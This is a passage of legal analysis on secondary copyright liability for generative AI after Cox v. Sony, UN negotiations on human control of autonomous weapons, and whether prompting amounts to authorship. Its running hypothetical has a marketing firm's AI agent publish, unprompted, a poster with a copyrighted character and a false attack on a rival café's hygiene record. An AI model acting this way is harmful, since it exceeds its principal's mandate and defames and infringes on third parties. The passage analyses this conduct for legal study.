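*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, involved the opposite situation. Over two years, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and could end with closing the account. In that time it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious verdict because subscribers paid a flat fee whether or not they infringed, but it upheld the contributory verdict because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew would infringe again.

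All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe does not prove this intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement, though only weakly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

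Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had closed off other routes to liability without a good reason. She would have kept the ordinary rule on aiding and abetting, under which a person is liable for helping somebody commit a wrong with the aim that they succeed. A court can sometimes infer that aim when a person knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. She thought Cox did not know enough, because a notice identified only the connection used to infringe, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served university housing, hospitals and smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

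Ochoa's stronger criticism is that the majority treated Sony and Cox alike. Sony sold a machine and never saw the buyer again, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with each subscriber and could have ended it once it learned that that subscriber was infringing.

Contributory infringement therefore does not depend on whether a provider can control its users. Cox could cut off its subscribers, and did so when they failed to pay, but it was not liable. Grokster had built its software so that it could not stop anyone, but it still lost because it had encouraged infringement. Ronald Mann of SCOTUSblog, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expected the Cox ruling to come up in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody designed to go astray.

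### Who copies when a user prompts and a model draws?

Both forms of secondary liability require a direct infringer. The person who pressed the button on a video recorder made the copy, but it is unclear whether the user or the provider of a generative model does. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic, partly because the publishers had not pointed to specific infringement by anyone other than Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

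American courts identify the direct infringer by asking whose "volitional conduct" made the copy. Volition here means causing the copy, and direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. The rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of the Church of Scientology had posted its texts to an online discussion group, and the servers of Netcom, an internet access provider, had copied them automatically. The court held that direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing if somebody else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

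In the *Cablevision* case of 2008, a cable company offered a video recorder that kept recordings on the company's servers. When a customer picked a programme and pressed record, the company's machines made the copy. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the customer had made the copy.

The AI search company Perplexity relies on this ruling in its defence against the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, which accuse it of giving users near-verbatim copies of their articles. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the user "presses the button" and the software does the rest, with nobody else acting between the question and the answer. Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reports that the company is using the same defence against CNN.

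The comparison with Cablevision works well for a user who asks for a copy of a particular article, but less well when the prompt does not identify any work. Cablevision's customers received the existing programme they chose, while a person who asks an image model for a superhero may get one that belongs to a studio. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege in their suit against the Chinese company MiniMax that its images often include backgrounds, costumes and accessories that the user never asked for. The provider selected the training data and runs the machine that supplies those details.

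Courts have not settled how much control makes a provider liable for infringement by its users. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), the judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists, said in 2024 that whether the claim was one of direct infringement or inducement depended on how the image model Stable Diffusion works and how others use it. A joint letter from the parties, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (2025), gives April 2027 as the trial date. According to the *Disney v. Midjourney Joint Rule 26f Report* (2025), the Hollywood studios suing the image generator Midjourney argue that it is the direct infringer and that, if the court instead finds that its subscribers are, Midjourney is liable for what they do.

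Possibly neither the provider nor the user caused the copy. The National Law Review points out that users with too little control over an output to count as its authors may also have too little to count as its copiers, unless they wrote the prompt to draw out a protected work.

*Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, Michael Goodyear's 2024 article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a student who asks a chatbot for a love song and unknowingly posts lyrics that resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". The student wanted a generic song, and the provider had probably tried to prevent copying. Since the system determined the words, Goodyear proposes that courts treat it as a fictitious legal person and as the direct infringer. People would then be liable only for their own conduct, such as encouraging the infringement. Developers would also be liable if they learned of a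 specific problem and did nothing to prevent a recurrence, a rule he calls "notice-and-revision". He argues that automatic liability for developers would keep small companies out of the market without preventing much infringement, because nobody can foresee every output.

The proposal rightly avoids pretending that the student chose the lyrics, but *Cox* removed much of its legal basis. Notice-and-revision makes a developer liable for knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it, the standard the Supreme Court rejected two years after the proposal. If a court adopted the fiction today, the direct infringer would have no assets, and a developer who ignored every notice might owe nothing.

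Vicarious infringement creates the opposite problem. Goodyear wants to avoid liability without fault, but a company can supervise an AI system it runs more fully than a shop can supervise its record counter. If the system were the infringer, the company would be liable without fault whenever it profited directly from the infringement. To get the result Goodyear wants, courts would also have to change the test for vicarious infringement.

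His argument from authorship is also weaker than it looks. He notes that the US Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works because nobody has enough control over the expression. But infringement, unlike authorship, doesn't require an original contribution, which is why someone who photocopies a novel still infringes. A court could therefore decide that a user or provider caused a copy without deciding that either was an author. In 2024, a Chinese court held a provider liable for images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

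### Suits against AI companies since Cox

Most secondary claims against AI companies have shrunk since March 2026. In the consolidated litigation against OpenAI in New York, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* agreed to drop their claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to its users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August the judge permanently dismissed those claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. He also refused to let the newspapers add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft. The publisher Ziff Davis lost its active claim in the same way, but it may still revive claims about some later models. The news publishers led by Advance Local Media had already given up their contributory claim in July, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox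 Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026).

In October 2025, the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic revived the claims she had dismissed in March. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reports that she treated the company's safeguards against reproducing lyrics as a sign that it knew what users were doing. Less than a month after *Cox*, Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) dropped both the contributory and the vicarious claims without giving a reason. *Cox* would readily explain dropping the contributory claim, since knowledge is no longer enough, but it did not address vicarious liability. The publishers also withdrew a vicarious claim from a second suit against Anthropic, as Wieduwilt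 reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*.

Claims that a provider actively encouraged infringement have done better. MiniMax markets its image and video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains why the judge let both the direct and the secondary claims go ahead in May. The studios alleged that MiniMax advertised the service with images of their characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. If the studios prove this, their case will look much more like Grokster than like Cox.

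The case against Midjourney may show what happens without such advertising. In July Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing from *Cox* that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. The studios replied that their complaints were full of evidence of intent and that the motion did not address their theory of vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by mid-October and that the parties were still exchanging evidence about training data.

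Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two other rulings that suggest where lower courts may still allow claims against providers. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors claimed that the chipmaker had given customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its software toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge considered only the scripts and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than 100 notices about specific pictures and, he said, received no response. The judge let his claims proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion in *Cox*, which requires encouragement and not just indifference.

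These rulings for the copyright owners only allow a case to continue, because courts at that stage assume the allegations are true. Nobody has yet won a secondary liability claim at trial over a generative model's output.

### Closer to Napster or to Cox?

A company that runs a model on its own servers, filters the results and charges for them can do more to stop infringement than Napster could. Napster saw file names, and Cox learned about infringement from notices. This company receives the prompt and has the output before the user does, so it can refuse the prompt, withhold the output or close the account. The user also needs the company's machines to get a picture from the service, whereas the sites that Google linked to would have kept showing their pictures without Google's links.

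Whether a provider had the ability to supervise its users may depend on how recognisable the copied work is. Napster had to police its users only as far as its system allowed. An AI company can readily block the most famous cartoon characters, but few could recognise every photograph by a little-known artist, and a filter cannot tell whether a user has a licence.

The same company resembles Cox in its state of mind. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement, and a filter is evidence that the company discourages copying and does not intend infringement. But the filter also helps a copyright owner argue for vicarious liability, by showing that the company could supervise its users. Running no filter helps the company little, because courts consider the power it had, even if it did not use that power.

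A vicarious claim is most likely to fail on the financial interest requirement. A flat subscription resembles Cox's monthly fee. The music publishers alleged that Anthropic was paid for each use, and the judge found that enough to allege a direct benefit (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint*, 2025). A stricter court could object that Anthropic earns the same when a user generates an original verse. Stronger evidence would be that people subscribe because they can get protected characters, much as shoppers came to the swap meet for counterfeits. Ochoa expects copyright owners to turn to vicarious claims now that *Cox* has narrowed contributory liability, and thinks some courts will accept advertising revenue as a direct benefit.

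A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is in Sony's position. It cannot filter use or cut off users once they have copies, so a vicarious claim is weak, and a contributory claim requires proof that the developer promoted infringement.

### Who answers for the character on the poster

The café owner started the campaign but did not ask for the character. If a court followed Perplexity's reading of *Cablevision*, the owner would be the direct infringer, and ignorance would be no defence. The marketing firm is the more natural candidate for direct infringer, since its agent produced the poster and published it without anyone choosing the picture.

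If the court picks the owner, the firm easily meets the first half of the vicarious test, because it could supervise the agent through its dashboard, stop button and choice of tools. The second half is doubtful because the firm would have earned the same fee for a poster without the character. The contributory claim fails unless the firm promoted its agent as a source of famous characters, even if the employee recognised the character on the dashboard and let it through. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, the employee's knowledge could matter a great deal, since it would concern one particular copy rather than an unknown person on a shared connection.

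If the firm is the direct infringer, the café's owner may be vicariously liable. The firm's status as an independent contractor is no defence, though it would protect the owner in an English defamation claim. The owner could have insisted on approving posts to the café's account and could have taken this one down. But the company that owns the character would still have to show that the poster brought in customers, because a poster that nobody noticed would give the café's owner no direct financial interest.

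The laboratory's liability depends on how it supplies the model. If the firm's agent sends each request to the laboratory's servers, the laboratory could have blocked a well-known character, and it is probably paid for each request. The copyright owner therefore has an arguable claim of vicarious liability. If the firm downloaded the model and runs it itself, the laboratory had no power over the poster. In either case, the laboratory is not contributorily liable for supplying a general-purpose model, even if it knew that some people use it to copy characters.

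All of these claims require that someone made the copy. If a court decided that neither the owner, the firm, nor the laboratory had caused it, the secondary claims would fail along with the direct ones, even if the employee could easily have pressed the stop button.

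## How much human control do rules on autonomous weapons require?

The Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles and aircraft once the crew switches it on, and nobody on board picks the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against clearly military targets in places with few civilians, but that machine learning is likely to widen their use.

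The tort and copyright cases are about who must pay after a harm, whereas the debate on autonomous weapons is about what people must control before and during an attack so that someone can be held accountable for it. No treaty settles this, but states have spent more than ten years trying to define control over largely independent systems, and their drafts describe it in more detail than any court has.

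### Three phrases for human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The Future of Life Institute credits Richard Moyes of Article 36 with coining the phrase.

The word "individual" matters because the group wanted a person to judge each attack on its own facts. A general who approves a month of air strikes has not controlled each one. The group reasoned from two extremes, holding that a machine using force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not have real control. In 2016 Moyes set out some conditions for control between these extremes. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about it and about the place and purpose of the attack. A person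 should be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

This leaves open how large one attack can be and how much the user has to know. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected in 2015 that campaigners risked demanding more control over autonomous weapons than soldiers have ever had over ordinary ones. A Second World War bomber crew often had little idea what its bombs would hit. Defenders of the standard can reply that the crew at least chose when and where to bomb, while an autonomous weapon may find its target hours after launch.

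Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Under that definition, the weapons can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The 2023 edition dropped the word "human", but this did not change the meaning because, as Sari points out, the directive defines an operator as a person.

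Under the directive, designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise judgment entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests some continuing influence over the weapon. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The United States has told other governments that the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task, and that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual operation. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It does require testing and training, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions to the approval requirement include supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack.

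American officials deny that this weakens accountability. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States argued that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people do not escape responsibility by using a weapon with autonomous functions, which is the tool view from tort law applied to war.

The third phrase comes from the United Nations. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any text. From 2024 its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft that came to require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term, and leaves out "meaningful". Under this wording,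 states need enough judgement and control to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law, but how much that is in a given setting remains open.

Much of the disagreement is about whether control is a duty in itself. If it is, a state could break the rule by using a weapon without proper human control, even if the weapon never struck a civilian. If control is only a means of obeying existing law, each state can choose its own means. Russia took the latter position in September 2026, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It called human control important but wanted states to decide on its forms, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria told the same meeting that humans must always stay in control and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

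### When a person sets the targets and the weapon finds them

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a system still meets this definition if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

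Suppose an operator tells a drone to patrol a valley for three hours and destroy any armoured vehicle of a certain type. The operator has chosen the kind of target, the place and the time, but the drone picks the particular vehicle. Under the draft, the drone is an autonomous weapon, however carefully the operator described the target. Someone who prompts a generative AI system does much the same thing, describing a kind of output and leaving the system to produce a particular one.

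Sari argues that even here neither identifying nor selecting targets is fully automated. Military planners narrow a large pool of possible targets in stages, and the weapon usually performs only the last steps. The useful question is therefore how the operator and the system divide the work.

That division matters because the law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, suggests that operators must complete this check before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty concerns the actual object attacked, which nobody knows until the weapon has found it. An operator may have good reason to think that every vehicle of that type in the valley belongs to the enemy, and still be wrong about one that drives in two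 hours later. On this view, operators must set good parameters, but doing so can't fulfil the whole duty.

The draft's definition would also not cover AI systems that only inform targeting decisions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. This gap affects generative systems in particular. A language model that recommended a hundred targets for an officer to approve in quick succession would fall outside the definition, although the officer might understand less about each target than the drone's operator did.

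### The control measures in the December draft

The draft listed five measures through which states should ensure judgement and control.

- *Chain of command.* A responsible chain of command and control operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, especially as they bear on the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and gives due regard to ethics.
- *Anticipated effects.* The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To achieve this they limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out by itself.
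- *Mission parameters.* The system cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention. The draft mentions real-time machine learning, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field could drift away from what its operators tested.
- *Deactivation.* People can switch the weapon off in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- *Perimeter and objects.* The weapon works within a defined perimeter and only against military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians.

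Most of the control the draft requires is exercised before launch. Nobody has to watch the weapon continuously or approve each strike. Even deactivation does not always need a person, because the draft allows self-neutralisation as an alternative, and a mine that goes dead after 48 hours would satisfy that. The draft treats control mainly as bounding what can happen, which is one of the five powers called control, and adds a power to stop.

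The limits reinforce one another. An operator who lets a drone attack radar installations at most twice, within ten square kilometres of desert and for one hour, can roughly predict the worst outcome. Removing any one of these limits makes the prediction much less certain. For example, a drone with no time limit might still be flying when refugees enter the area.

Under a separate part of the draft on accountability, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States were to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and to investigate possible violations of the law of war. They were also to take measures against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily.

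### What the final report weakened

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. It contains the first set of elements for an instrument on these weapons that the states in the group have agreed by consensus. The states dropped several provisions to reach that agreement.

According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported text. The final version:

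- removed the references to design and development;
- removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability;
- removed the reference to ethical considerations;
- narrowed the legal scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the branch that governs armed conflict.

When the chair presented the report, he worded the last point more broadly, as requiring compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. That wording could include human rights law, which still applies in wartime.

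The loss of traceability probably matters most for accountability. If investigators cannot reconstruct why a weapon fired, they will struggle to tell an operator's mistake from a design fault. The loss of predictability was less surprising. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the group had repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it, and that national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

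An earlier change removed the limit on what the weapons may attack. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the July draft no longer restricted them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return. A weapon that identified the bus as a target while soldiers were using it might strike it later, when it was carrying only civilians. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not contain.

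EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, notes that the definition in paragraph 25 has changed as well. It now covers weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts required functional integration. Under the earlier wording, a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it, so a weather station that sends data to a missile battery did not count. The new wording may cover a loose network of sensors and software that changes from one attack to the next, which would make it harder to say who is operating the system at any moment.

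Paragraph 25 also refers to a capability to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If the attack's planners have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves, they have determined the targets. If they have only named a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon remains within the definition.

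The requirement of control remained, with a list of ways to exercise it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from that final week, strongly recommended adding "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the closing statements, the chair and Türkiye both spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. Türkiye put on record that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the paragraph on control allows a weapon to perform functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters a human has already authorised.

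Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference in November would open negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. On 21 November the states agreed to keep talking until 2028, when the experts will report back. The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, but the decision does not describe it as legally binding. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase the experts' draft had left out.

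### Control without a hand on the trigger

The diplomats never explained why limits set beforehand should count as control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an explanation in 2018. They extended Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control from a reasons-responsive process within one person to the whole arrangement of people, devices and institutions that produces an outcome, and set two conditions for meaningful human control over it.

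The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose a commander has good reason to spare a vehicle carrying wounded people. A weapon tracks that reason if it would hold its fire when such a vehicle appeared. A weapon that fires at every warm object in an area doesn't track it, even if a soldier launched the weapon by hand.

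The *tracing* condition requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers apply the same idea to drunk drivers, who may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash but are still responsible for it because they chose to drink and drive.

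Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger. Someone who designed, tested and launched a weapon well can satisfy both even if they are asleep when it fires. A drone pilot who approves strikes from a blurred picture under time pressure may satisfy neither, despite firing the weapon. The account explains why the UN draft gives so much weight to testing, training and limits, and why Article 36 was right that pressing a button is not enough control.

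It has also met serious objections, one of which concerns whose reasons count. A commander may have reason to destroy a bridge quickly, while the law and the people living next to it give reasons to wait. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later ranked reasons by how close they are to the act, from an operator's immediate intention to a society's general norms. This ranking helps describe the conflict but does not resolve it.

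Tracking is also hard to verify in a system that learned its behaviour from data. Tests show what the system did in the tested cases, and it may have done the right thing for an irrelevant reason. A weapon with an image classifier might spare ambulances in every trial only because they are white.

A deeper worry is that tracking describes good behaviour rather than control. A machine that did the right thing on its own would track human reasons perfectly, even if nobody could change what it did. Tracing is meant to add a responsible human, but it requires that person to have knowledge rather than power over the machine. An engineer who understood a weapon's defects and argued unsuccessfully against using it might meet the tracing condition without having controlled anything.

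Accountability also matters mainly when something has gone wrong, and in those cases the system has often failed to track the right reasons. The account then implies that nobody had meaningful control. This may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm that someone should answer for although no one meets the conditions for doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their conditions are a standard for design, and that anyone who deploys a system knowing it doesn't meet them is to blame for that decision. This reply works when people knew the system fell short, but much less well when they honestly believed it met the conditions.

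### More control for some weapons than for others

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini think that a single formula for all weapons is a mistake. They ask what people are supposed to contribute and name three functions: catching malfunctions before they do harm, being available to answer for violations, and ensuring that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. They then use a five-step scale devised by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

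1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. The software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the first two levels by default, but states could agree on exceptions depending on the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works. A gun that defends a ship against missiles might operate with only a human veto, because the sea around it is nearly empty and the crew has seconds to react, but a weapon that seeks out people in a town could not.

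The model gives "context-appropriate" a definite meaning, and its strict default requires those who want less control to justify it. Its weakness is political, because the exceptions depend on international agreement and states have not even agreed to bind themselves to the general principle. It also assumes that a person at the higher levels of control deliberates, which the number of suggested targets may prevent.

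All of these levels concern the people who use a weapon. In 2022, Marta Bo asked whether the programmers of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars control the effects of what they build. Bo argues that they can, even though they do not decide when or where to launch a weapon, and an enemy may jam it or a soldier may misuse it. Programmers' control begins during development and can extend to the system's behaviour in use, as far as they could understand and foresee the risk of a crime. If trials show that a weapon mistakes school buses for troop carriers and its programmers release it unchanged, a later attack on a school bus lies within their causal control, whereas an attack caused by an unforeseeable form of jamming does not.

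Bo's argument concerns criminal responsibility, which also requires a guilty state of mind. A programmer who hoped the fault would never matter may lack one. But the test of foreseeable risk can be used outside criminal law, and it resembles the UK taskforce's view of when developers should be liable in tort. The test also shows what the expert group lost by removing design and development from its text, since programmers have most control at that stage.

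### Commanders who could have stopped it

Criminal law has an older way of holding people responsible for violence that others carry out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty because of crimes by their subordinates if three things are true:

- They had effective control over the subordinates.
- They knew, or should have known, that the subordinates were committing crimes or were about to.
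- They failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or to have the offenders punished.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained this in 1998 in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. It convicted the camp's commander based on his actual authority, without requiring a formal appointment. Rank is not enough without real power. In the employment cases, by contrast, an unused right to give orders may be enough.

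A commander with real power over troops may still be limited in what they can do. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. A majority acquitted him on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander in another country could do. The court's statute sets a higher bar on knowledge for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

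Command responsibility is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon because the weapon isn't a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software for the same reason. A commander who launches the weapon is directly responsible for that decision. A more senior commander is responsible only if the person who launched it committed a crime, and an operator who was surprised by what the weapon did probably did not. No one can punish a weapon, although a commander can withdraw it from service.

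The doctrine, however, combines elements that the other tests use separately. It requires actual power, some knowledge and a failure to act, but the commander need not have ordered the crime or wanted it to happen. Cox escaped contributory liability even though it could close accounts and had received notices. A commander with real power over troops and specific warnings about them would be at serious risk of conviction.

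In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the question of which organisation should hold such power over a generative model. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Its position follows the logic of command, in which those who answer for an attack should control the means. Anthropic's position follows Bo's reasoning, since the developer knows best how its model fails and can foresee what others might not.

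OpenAI accepted terms that bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Defense Department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a human to approve each target, so the Pentagon largely decides when the bar applies. A developer also can't always enforce its contractual limits, because it may not be able to see what a military customer does on closed networks.

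### The firm's limits and the UN draft

Of the measures in the December draft, the marketing firm comes closest to meeting the one on deactivation, because its employee can stop the agent with a button. But the draft calls for deactivation in time, and the agent publishes a poster within seconds of finishing it, which leaves even an employee who is watching very little time to act. On Sharkey's scale, the firm is at level four while the employee is watching and at level five otherwise. A rule that switched the agent off after three posts, or at closing time, would have met the draft's alternative without anyone working overnight, though it would not have stopped this poster if it was among the first three.

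The measure on mission parameters is easy to meet, and nearly useless, when instructions are vague. The owner asked for a summer campaign, and an attack on a rival's hygiene record looks like a change of mission. But neither the owner nor the firm had limited what the campaign could say, so it is hard to show that the agent went beyond its parameters.

The firm does worst on anticipated effects. It did not restrict the subjects, the pictures or the number of posts, although false claims and famous characters are known risks of such models. It could at least have forbidden the agent to name other businesses. It also had no real chain of command, because nobody was assigned to judge whether a poster was lawful before it appeared. If the firm gave the agent access only to the café's account, that would count as a perimeter.

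Such a perimeter would do little good, however. Limits on area and duration work for a weapon because its effects stay close to where it strikes, but a false statement on one café's page can reach the whole town within hours, and screenshots may circulate after the owner has deleted it. The limit on types of target applies only partly to generative AI. A list of licensed pictures resembles a list of permitted military objects, but no sensor or list can establish whether a sentence about a hygiene inspection is true.

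The UN draft also assumes one organisation with ranks, training and discipline. The owner, the firm and the laboratory are separate businesses linked by contracts, and the owner has had no training in what the agent can do. The draft shows what somebody ought to control, but not how to divide accountability among three parties who each controlled part of the system, or how to compensate the rival café.

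A lower standard of control seems reasonable for the firm, since a poster kills nobody and the owner can publish a correction. But states tolerate a ship's gun that fires by itself largely because an incoming missile leaves no time to ask anyone. That reason doesn't apply to a café's summer campaign, which could have waited for someone to check it.

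## Does writing the prompt amount to control?

The café owner contributed only a prompt to the poster. The fullest official answer to whether prompting amounts to control comes from copyright registration. American copyright belongs only to human authors, so the officials who register works have to decide how much of a generated picture a person determined.

### The Copyright Office's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which dealt with this question. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of the output. It treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, while copyright protects only the particular way somebody expresses an idea. In the Office's view, the system mostly determines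 that expression.

To illustrate this, the Office gave Google's chatbot Gemini a long prompt. It asked for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, with highly detailed wood and particular lighting. The picture showed the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the detailed wood. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt left out, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office ran the same prompt again and got a very different picture.

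The Office compared prompting with commissioning an artist. American courts hold that clients who describe what they want, even in detail, are not authors. In a dispute over a sculpture, an appeals court held that conceiving the work and giving the sculptor detailed directions was not enough to make a nonprofit organisation the author. The exception is a client whose instructions leave only mechanical work. A man who told a printer exactly how to rescale and reprint a set of maps was their author, because the printer did not change the substance of his expression.

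The Office thinks a prompter is in a weaker position than a client, who can at least oversee, direct and understand a human artist. The law firm Perkins Coie objects in *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance* that the Office never clearly explains why someone with enough influence over the result can't count as overseeing and directing the system. This is fair, since clients often have little idea how a painter arrives at a picture. The map case gives the Office a better argument, because it depended on how much the client left for someone else to decide.

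According to the Copyright Office, writing more prompts does not make the user an author. Copyright protects original expression, not effort, and submitting a revised prompt is like "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Choosing a favourite does not make the user an author either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that if he walked into a gallery looking for an elephant at sunset and found a painting that fit his idea, he would not be its author.

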